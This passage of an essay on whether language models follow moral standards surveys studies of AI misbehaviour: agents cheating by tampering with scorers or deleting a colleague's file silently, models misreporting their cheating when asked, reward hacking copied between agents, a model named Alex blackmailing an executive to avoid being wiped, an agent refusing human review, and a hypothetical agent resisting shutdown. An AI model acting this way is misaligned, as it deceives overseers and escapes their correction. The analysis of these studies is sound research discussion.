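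The design resembles the comparison of explanations proposed earlier for telling a learned reason from a conditioned response. All the models started from the same requests, and mainly the grounds for refusing varied. Those grounds evidently affected the models' statements, so more than a habit of refusing carried over to them.

The small model may have learned a standard, or only a stereotype of the sort of character who holds it. The persona selection model predicts the spread in either case. The larger model wrote the training replies with a constitution in its context, so they probably contain a lot of talk about duties or outcomes, and a small model that had picked up this vocabulary would tend to agree with statements containing it. The statements are also close to caricature, since few Kantians would say that they never think about consequences, though a stereotyped Kantian would.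 And when the model agrees that it would say something, this shows only that it voices a standard.

The misconduct in the experiments by Betley and colleagues spreads so widely that it also suggests a stereotype. Real people are usually less consistent than villains in stories, who tend to be bad in every way. A man may cheat on his taxes for years and never miss his daughter's birthday. A model that becomes a villain after learning one narrow fault may be reasoning from fiction about what bad people are like. The control experiment is evidence against this, because a model relying on a crude stereotype of bad programmers would also have misbehaved after training on insecure code requested for a security class.

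Testing whether a model follows a standard or imitates a stereotype requires cases where the two lead to different behavior. Scrupulous characters in fiction keep their promises no matter what, but under the actual standard of promising, the person owed a promise can cancel it. Researchers could train a model narrowly on factual honesty, with no promises in the examples, and then put it in Wei et al.'s simulated office. If the model imitated the stereotype, it would book the room it had promised a colleague even after the colleague cancelled. If it grasped the standard, it would stop when that colleague cancelled but carry on if a bystander told it not to bother. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

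### What agents do when cheating pays

An agent with a task, tools and a chance to cut corners gives another kind of evidence, because its actions have effects beyond the conversation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

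*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

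| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these models learned from human writing, nearly all of which treats wrecking a colleague's work and keeping quiet about it as wrong. The spread in their behavior therefore shows that learning from human text does not by itself make an agent act on such a standard. It also shows that learning from human text doesn't prevent an agent from behaving well, as someone might have feared if they thought models would inherit all our temptations.

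Post-training may well explain the difference, but these figures aren't enough to establish that, because the models also differ in size, pretraining texts, and how much reasoning they do before acting. Nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The figures for Google's models do rule out the idea that each company gives all its models the same character. The experiments on narrow training are better evidence that post-training matters, because the researchers started from a single model.

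A low score is also limited evidence that the standard guides the agent. The agent may refrain from cheating because its developers punished this particular kind of cheating in training, or because it suspects a test. The average also doesn't distinguish an agent that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others from one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. Both score 4%, though in a person we would treat a blind spot quite differently from occasional lapses. The uncertainty is also large, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Without a human score, nobody can say whether 8% is worse than a tired office worker would do.

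Models that cheat may not realise they are doing so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. Each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. When AISI asked the models about it, they did not always admit what they had tried to do, and AISI says they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. If so, the fault lies in how the models represent the rule; otherwise, they fail even to voice a standard that they could state about somebody else.

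Spelling out a rule helps to show whether a model broke it through misunderstanding, since a model that merely misunderstood should then comply. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without any warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden acts and said that cheating would mean automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. Misunderstanding could therefore account for much of the cheating, although the threat of failure may explain part of the drop.

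The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for the solution towards probing the system that ran the test. An agent that had grasped the point of solving the problem honestly would have given up both, so the models seem to have been working around particular prohibitions. In four models the instructions seemed to increase cheating, but each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the increase could be due to chance.

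Agents also learn from each other what passes as acceptable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did the same, including agents of a kind that rarely cheat alone.

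Vaid also changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when the label said "rejected". After an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% of agents still cheated. The agents seem to have followed the example and largely disregarded the verdict attached to it. Copying an accepted cheat could be seen as sensitivity to a practice, since newcomers to an office learn the real rules by watching what people get away with, and an accepted cheat is some evidence that the official rule isn't enforced. But a practice is kept going by correction of the kind the reviewer gave, which had little effect on these agents.

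The habit also lasted when Vaid gave the agents a different problem and a blank record. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been blank. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with only 2% of the others. Low scores like that 2% can mislead, because an agent that behaves well alone may keep to a standard only as long as no agent nearby breaks it. This matters to a company that runs a tenant's reminders through a team of agents.

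### The tests side by side

The table lists what each kind of test varies, which result would be evidence that a standard guides the model, and how people are most likely to misread the outcome.

| Test | What it varies | Result that would count for guidance by a standard | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions (Haas and colleagues) | Whether the familiar-sounding answer is right | The model gives the right answer to new cases of many kinds, and acts on it | One pass proves understanding |
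| Rewording and change of format | Only the words or layout | Verdicts and actions stay the same | Any shift proves that the model has no standard |
| Added clutter (Kilov and colleagues; Lazar) | Irrelevant detail around the same facts | An agent finds the fact that matters in a real inbox and acts on it | Steady answers are correct answers |
| Marked reasoning (*MOREBENCH*) | The dilemma, with expert criteria for each | Altering a reason in the trace alters what the model does | A well-argued trace is what produced the decision |
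| Ladders of choices (Lazar) | How much of one good or bad thing is at stake | Choices follow the order that the model itself gives | Sorting the rungs correctly is the same as using the order |
| Requests to get round a rule (Lazar) | Whether the rule deserves obedience | The model refuses only where there is a reason to | Frequent refusal means high standards |
| Narrow training on bad conduct (Betley and colleagues) | Whether the user asked for the insecure code | Misconduct spreads only where there was a betrayal, and only to cases like it | Wide spread shows a deep grasp of right and wrong |
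| Narrow training on good conduct (Del Pinal and colleagues) | The grounds for refusing | The model acts on those grounds where a stereotype would act differently | Agreeing with a theory's slogans is following the theory |
| Cheating rates (Gray Swan) | The model and the scenario | Low rates persist in new scenarios that the agent takes to be real | Differences between models measure the effect of post-training |
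| Explicit rules (Kouremetis) | How fully the instructions forbid cheating | The agent also gives up cheats that nobody listed | Less cheating means that the agent has taken the point |
| Teammates' records (Vaid) | What others did, and whether it was accepted | The agent stops copying a cheat once somebody has rejected it | An agent that is honest alone will be honest in a team |

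## What the answer means for the orthogonality thesis

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a model could adopt human standards, but its intelligence would not force it to. If better tests showed that an assistant keeps its promises because it treats them as reasons, that result would be consistent with the thesis. Some people would still conclude that Bostrom was wrong, and that anything clever enough to learn human language will come to want roughly what people want.

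Take an invented agent whose only final goal is to keep its user talking for as long as possible. It promises a reminder for Friday if promising prolongs the conversation, and it sends the reminder only if sending it does too. People who argue about orthogonality may have any of these claims in mind:

1. An agent like this is possible, however intelligent it is.
2. An agent like this is irrational, because it ignores a reason to keep its word.
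3. Training on human text is likely to produce an agent like this.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims only that high intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Whether an intelligent agent with inhuman goals would be defective is a separate question, and Foot's argument that people who see no reason to keep promises are defective bears on it. Pretraining bears on a third question, which is whether we should expect such an agent to be produced. Someone can accept that the agent is possible and would be defective without expecting language model training to produce one.

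| What a model might share with people | Is the agent possible? | Is it irrational? | Is training likely to produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human life-form | No bearing | Yes, on Foot's view, but no model has this life-form | Bears only indirectly, since people wrote the training text |
| Human practices | No bearing | Perhaps, if a practice gives its participants reasons | Less likely, if people's corrections change what the agent does |
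| A human second nature | No bearing | Perhaps, since the agent could recognise the reason it ignores | Less likely, since such an agent would care about more than talk |

How much a model shares with people doesn't affect the first claim. Even if a model shared everything with us, the agent that only wants conversation would still be possible.

### A clever agent with a bad aim

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise the goal can be anything, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

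Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at achieving ends, whether or not those ends are good. His thesis is therefore compatible with judging an agent "defective in practical reason", since that judgment is about how well the agent responds to reasons. Foot's cool calculating man responds badly to reasons but may be very good at getting what he wants. Foot even has to suppose that such a man could exist in order to call him defective.

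Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't need it, because an agent's moral beliefs might motivate it a little while some stronger desire overrides them. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand those facts.

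This can look like settling the question by definition. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses an objection of this kind by Müller and Cannon. They argue that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so an AI that surpassed people in every kind of thinking could too, and it should notice that making paperclips forever is not worthwhile. Dung replies that an agent can be able to reconsider a goal without having a motive to change it. The agent that wants conversation could write an excellent essay on whether conversation is worth so much, but it would also see that giving up the goal would lead to less conversation, which it would count as a reason to keep the goal.

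But people do change their deepest goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that the human equivalents of final goals may be drives such as the need for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since the farm boy in Foot's example chose to die rather than join the SS. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in whether they change their final goals, which is harder to refute but explains less.

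The definition has a practical justification, because skill at planning largely determines what a system can do to the world, whether or not philosophers call the system irrational. But Bostrom says in a note that his thesis is only about what is logically possible, so it gives no reason to expect a system that counts grains of sand rather than a helpful assistant.

In the same paper, Bostrom guessed that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models are evidence against that guess, because pretraining gives a network many human-like concerns, or at least the ability to simulate them, without anyone writing them down.

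### Learning values along with facts

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together. His argument starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what matters in a situation without first examining everything. A chess player with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would have to consider 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. A 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could evaluate them all, so any intelligent agent must ignore nearly everything before it begins to think.

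Heylighen holds that values do this filtering. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison kills it. A language model gets its filter from human writing. It continues a text in ways people would find plausible, and what people find plausible depends partly on what they care about. If asked to design a very efficient paperclip factory, the model would be as unlikely as a human engineer to suggest using human bodies as raw material.

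The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some filter, but not that the filter must be moral. Chess programs successfully ignore most sequences of moves, and they are designed only to win. An agent that wanted only conversation might be quick to notice that a user was lonely or couldn't sleep, and notice little else about them. So Heylighen's argument doesn't rule out such an agent. It is relevant to what training is likely to produce, because developers who start from a pretrained model already have the human filter and would have to work to replace it.

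Heylighen thinks replacing it with a single goal would also make the model less flexible and less intelligent. That may be true of a goal as narrow as making paperclips. But developers already reward agents for measurable success on tasks, and the agents that cheat in Gray Swan's tests are still very capable.

He also denies that language models have any drive to survive. Organisms have one because those that failed to maintain themselves left no descendants. A language model has only what he calls acquired preferences, and its goals come from its users. He makes an exception for agents that can copy themselves with variations, since selection would then favour the copies that spread best.

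Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, does not require a drive. Many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. An agent that wants conversation cannot converse once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it is indifferent to its own existence. Heylighen replies that no agent could list and remove every obstacle to its goal, since these would include termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents. But an agent doesn't need a complete list to try to stop a person from switching it off.

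Bostrom's account of means and ends also supports something like a defence of promising. An agent that nobody trusts will miss useful deals, so it might do well to make honouring its commitments a *final* goal and to let others verify that it has done so. It would then keep its word even when breaking it would serve its other goals better. This is close to Foot's point that people need promises because they cannot always use force, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on any claim about a species. If others cannot inspect the agent's goals, though, it may be easier for the agent just to appear trustworthy.

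### Understanding without caring

Peter Railton bases a similar hope on how people learn. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he draws on neuroscience and psychology to explain how humans and other animals acquire moral capabilities as their thinking and emotions develop, and asks whether artificial systems could develop similarly.

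Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations have a common root, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as part of his evidence. If he is right, moral sensitivity could be a deep feature of capable AI systems, hard to remove without damaging their other abilities. An amoral superintelligence would then be an unlikely result of training, but Railton does not claim that it is impossible, so his hypothesis is consistent with Bostrom's thesis as stated.

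Dung answers that Railton's evidence connects intelligence with moral *understanding*, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about final goals. A superintelligence might answer questions about what one ought to do better than anyone else and still not care about doing it. This may be a little unfair to Railton, whose definition includes responding appropriately as well as detecting. But an agent can detect without responding appropriately, as when a swindler accurately detects a widow's trust and uses it to take her money.

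Dung considers another argument, from Häggström, that connects understanding with motivation. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. If they are true, a superintelligence would be moved to act well. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement involves motivation.

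Dung replies that the last premise is about what *counts* as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and went on killing, philosophers who accept this premise would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. In the terms used here, they would call its statement surface imitation, which might be correct but would not protect anyone from the machine.

Dung says that one would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities in order to undermine the orthogonality thesis. He thinks reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward its developers specify, suggests the opposite. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a foolish one. For example, some systems that play video games have learned to go round in circles forever because doing so collects points.

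Dung leaves open whether the very broad abilities of a superintelligence could come from just any reward, and whether his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning. Both gaps matter for language models, which gain much of their ability by predicting text. But what they learn from prediction also supports Dung's view, since the same knowledge of promises helps a model write both a swindler's letters and an honest man's. Railton's hypothesis is more likely to hold for the finished assistant, in which post-training has strengthened one character. Removing that character's decency might also damage its judgement, which would be worth testing.

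### Rational action without a final goal

In *After Orthogonality*, an essay published in The Gradient in February 2026, Peli Grietzer rejects the picture of intelligence serving a separate goal. He argues that rational people don't have final goals but act within practices, which contain their own ways of acting and criteria for judging actions. His main example is mathematics, for which he draws on an account by the mathematician Terence Tao. A good proof tends to lead to more good mathematics, and mathematicians promote mathematics mainly by doing it well. By contrast, a community of scientists who cared only about how many people believed the truth might promote it through fraud, bribery and slander.

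Grietzer's formula for this is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". To care about honesty is to promote honesty honestly. He gives a rough decision rule for it, which for promises would be

value of an action = *f*(how faithful the action is) + *g*(how faithful the agent's later actions will be)

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and *g*'s is lower. Suppose *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3, and an agent could break its promise to one user to gain the chance to keep a million others. Keeping the promise is worth at least 10 and breaking it at most 3, so the agent keeps it. An agent that maximised the number of kept promises would break it. Under this rule, the agent acts like the friend who drives to the airport without asking how many other promises might be broken as a result.

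Grietzer thinks that this way of acting could be natural for AI as well as people. Training reinforces whatever succeeds, so if honest actions lead to more honesty, their success strengthens the habit of acting honestly. By contrast, an agent that pursues honesty as a goal might set up dishonest means that then take over, as a secret police may take over the government it serves.

This works only if acting well reliably helps an agent to go on acting well. Grietzer's example is a kind engineering manager, who can keep becoming more effective without becoming less kind because there are always more kind techniques to learn. Whether this holds for agents under commercial pressure is an empirical question. The same structure also fits some bad practices. Vengeance leads to more vengeance, and cheating spread readily among Vaid's agents once they saw a teammate get away with it. Grietzer admits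 that some forms of what he calls "anti-excellence" can promote themselves.

Grietzer accepts that an agent devoted to a good practice could still be dangerous. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool as part of doing mathematics, but it might also seize the Earth's resources for more computing power. An AI marriage therapist on Mars might do the same for the sake of one couple. Grietzer answers that agents also need virtues such as kindness and honesty, which govern how they pursue every practice. An agent that joined a human practice would therefore also need the standards that stop people from sacrificing everything else to their work.

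The essay does not refute Bostrom's thesis, despite its title, because Grietzer grants that goal-maximising agents may also be a natural kind of agent. He instead offers developers a different kind of agent to aim for.

### What else people have written down

Heylighen assumes that the people who wrote the training text mostly follow ordinary ethical norms, and that their texts are very unlikely to contain plans to commit murder or embezzle money. He seems to overlook crime fiction and court reports, which often describe such plans. He also remarks that history is full of coups, poisonings and conspiracies. We know about most of these from written accounts, and even a writer who condemns a plot usually has to explain how it worked.

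A model that predicts such text well can therefore simulate a plotter, which may help explain the villainous models that Betley and colleagues produced.

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, for example, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) put a model called Alex in charge of a firm's email shortly before the firm was due to wipe and replace it. The inbox revealed that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one run, Alex sent him an anonymous threat to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe within 30 minutes. Alex had been instructed to put business results above ethical constraints, which no doubt made the threat more likely. But nobody had suggested blackmail, and the plan resembles the plot of a thriller.

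Heylighen mentions that a model might attempt blackmail for a user, and he expects additional training to prevent it. But if the model needs that training, human text has not made it safe by default.

Pretraining on human text probably makes a model less likely to have paperclip-like aims and more likely to commit ordinary human wrongs such as blackmail. This differs from what Bostrom feared in 2012, and it is reassuring because people have thousands of years of practice at recognising blackmail, but less so if the blackmailer is much cleverer than they are.

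### When virtue conflicts with deference

Alex had been trained to be virtuous. Del Pinal and colleagues wanted to know whether a model with a human-like ideal of character would also defer to people. They wrote one constitution for a "virtuous" agent, based on Aristotle and his modern followers. It called for honesty, justice and temperance, as well as autonomy, dignity and self-worth. They wrote another for a "subordinate" agent, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave. This agent accepts the goals that human authorities set and values obedience.

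The researchers trained the models much as in the earlier work on narrow training. For Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, they used 2,000 examples per constitution. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and the rest were split between harmful requests and questions about topics like power, self-improvement and human oversight. They trained a control model on only the helpful half. For another version, they replaced the virtuous constitution with a single instruction such as "Be virtuous", so the model had to rely on its own idea of virtue.

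The researchers then ran three tests:

- The agent learns from its inbox that the firm has made a decision affecting it, for example to retire it, to require approval for its actions or to withdraw its tools. The score is how often it acts against the decision in 2,400 runs.
- Another model plays somebody who tries to persuade the agent to give up some power or independence. A judge rates its resistance from 1 to 10 in 50 scenarios.
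- The firm's own expert has warned in writing that a plan is illegal or dangerous, and the managers tell the agent to authorise it anyway. The score is how often it does so in 2,460 runs.

| Training | Acted against decisions affecting it | Resistance under pressure | Authorised the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers only | 54.3% | 4.8 | 17.5% |
| "Be virtuous" | 43.7% | Not tested | 8.7% |
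| Virtuous constitution | 51.2% | 6.0 | 8.5% |
| Subordinate constitution | 29.3% | 3.9 | 63.0% |

The safety of an obedient agent depends on the people instructing it. The subordinate agent gave up its independence most easily, and it also authorised most of the harmful plans. In one, a drug company wanted to launch a drug that might seriously harm about 3% of patients. The subordinate agent released it in 85.0% of runs, and the virtuous agent in 48.3%.

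The paper's title suggests that virtue made the models more dangerous, but the comparison with the control only partly supports this. In the inbox test, the virtuous agent resisted slightly less than the model with no constitution. It resisted more only under pressure in conversation. A separate experiment with Mistral 7B supports the title better. The researchers asked a version already trained to be harmless whether it would endorse 779 statements about things like acquiring power or escaping oversight, and it gave the risky answer to 32.3% of them. Training on 1,000 more examples based on the virtuous constitution raised this to 52.9%, while 1,000 subordinate examples lowered it to 14.6%. With a less discerning method of judging the answers, the virtuous examples produced a smaller rise, from 45.8% to 54.8%.

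The category "acting against a decision" is also broad. It includes blackmail, but also a polite email asking the firm to reconsider, which a good employee might well send. An agent that blackmails an executive, or releases the drug in nearly half of its runs, has not become virtuous in any sense Aristotle would recognise. The experiment tests training on a description of virtue, which is not the same as acquiring virtue.

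One conversation shows the conflict more clearly than the totals. An agent at a law firm decides which documents the firm may keep confidential. When a colleague proposes that a person check every decision, the agent points out that reviewers already agree with 99.1% of its decisions and that the checks would delay cases by weeks or months. Told that the checks will become firm policy, it says it will not comply on those terms. Many able lawyers would make the same argument about themselves, and some people would admire them for it, but such checks exist partly to catch the mistakes of people who are confident they are right.

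A virtuous agent can still accept oversight. A good doctor who joins a new hospital can accept supervision because her colleagues cannot yet know how good she is. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to have a good character and not to undermine oversight. Grietzer suggests treating openness to correction as a virtue that an agent practises. An agent that treated its own correctability as a goal to maximise might seize power to stop people from making it less correctable. Del Pinal and colleagues compared two extremes and did not test a constitution that combined a strong character with acceptance of oversight, though they say researchers should try other constitutions.

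### Sharing our standards and being safe

Del Pinal and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean dispositions that would make a very capable AI more independent of people and better able to control them. They don't mean that it would wish people harm. A virtuous superintelligence might want humanity to flourish, but they point out that whether we flourished "would not be entirely up to us".

Sharing human standards and being safe for humans can therefore each occur without the other. An alarm clock is safe but shares none of our standards. Many tyrants were dangerous even though they had a human life-form, a human upbringing and a place in human practices, and some sincerely believed they were doing what was right. Human standards of independence also developed among people, who need sleep, grow old and can usually stop one another. The same independence would be far more dangerous in something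 that people could not stop, even if it had the best intentions.

Caring about promises can conflict with accepting shutdown. Suppose an agent has promised to send a user a reminder on Friday, and the company decides to shut it down on Thursday. An agent that doesn't care about promises has no reason to object. One that takes them as seriously as a conscientious person does has a reason to keep running until Friday, because the company can't release it from a promise it made to the user. A sensible person in that position would tell the user, ask somebody else to send the reminder, and leave, but an agent that had learned only that promises must be kept might try to keep running.
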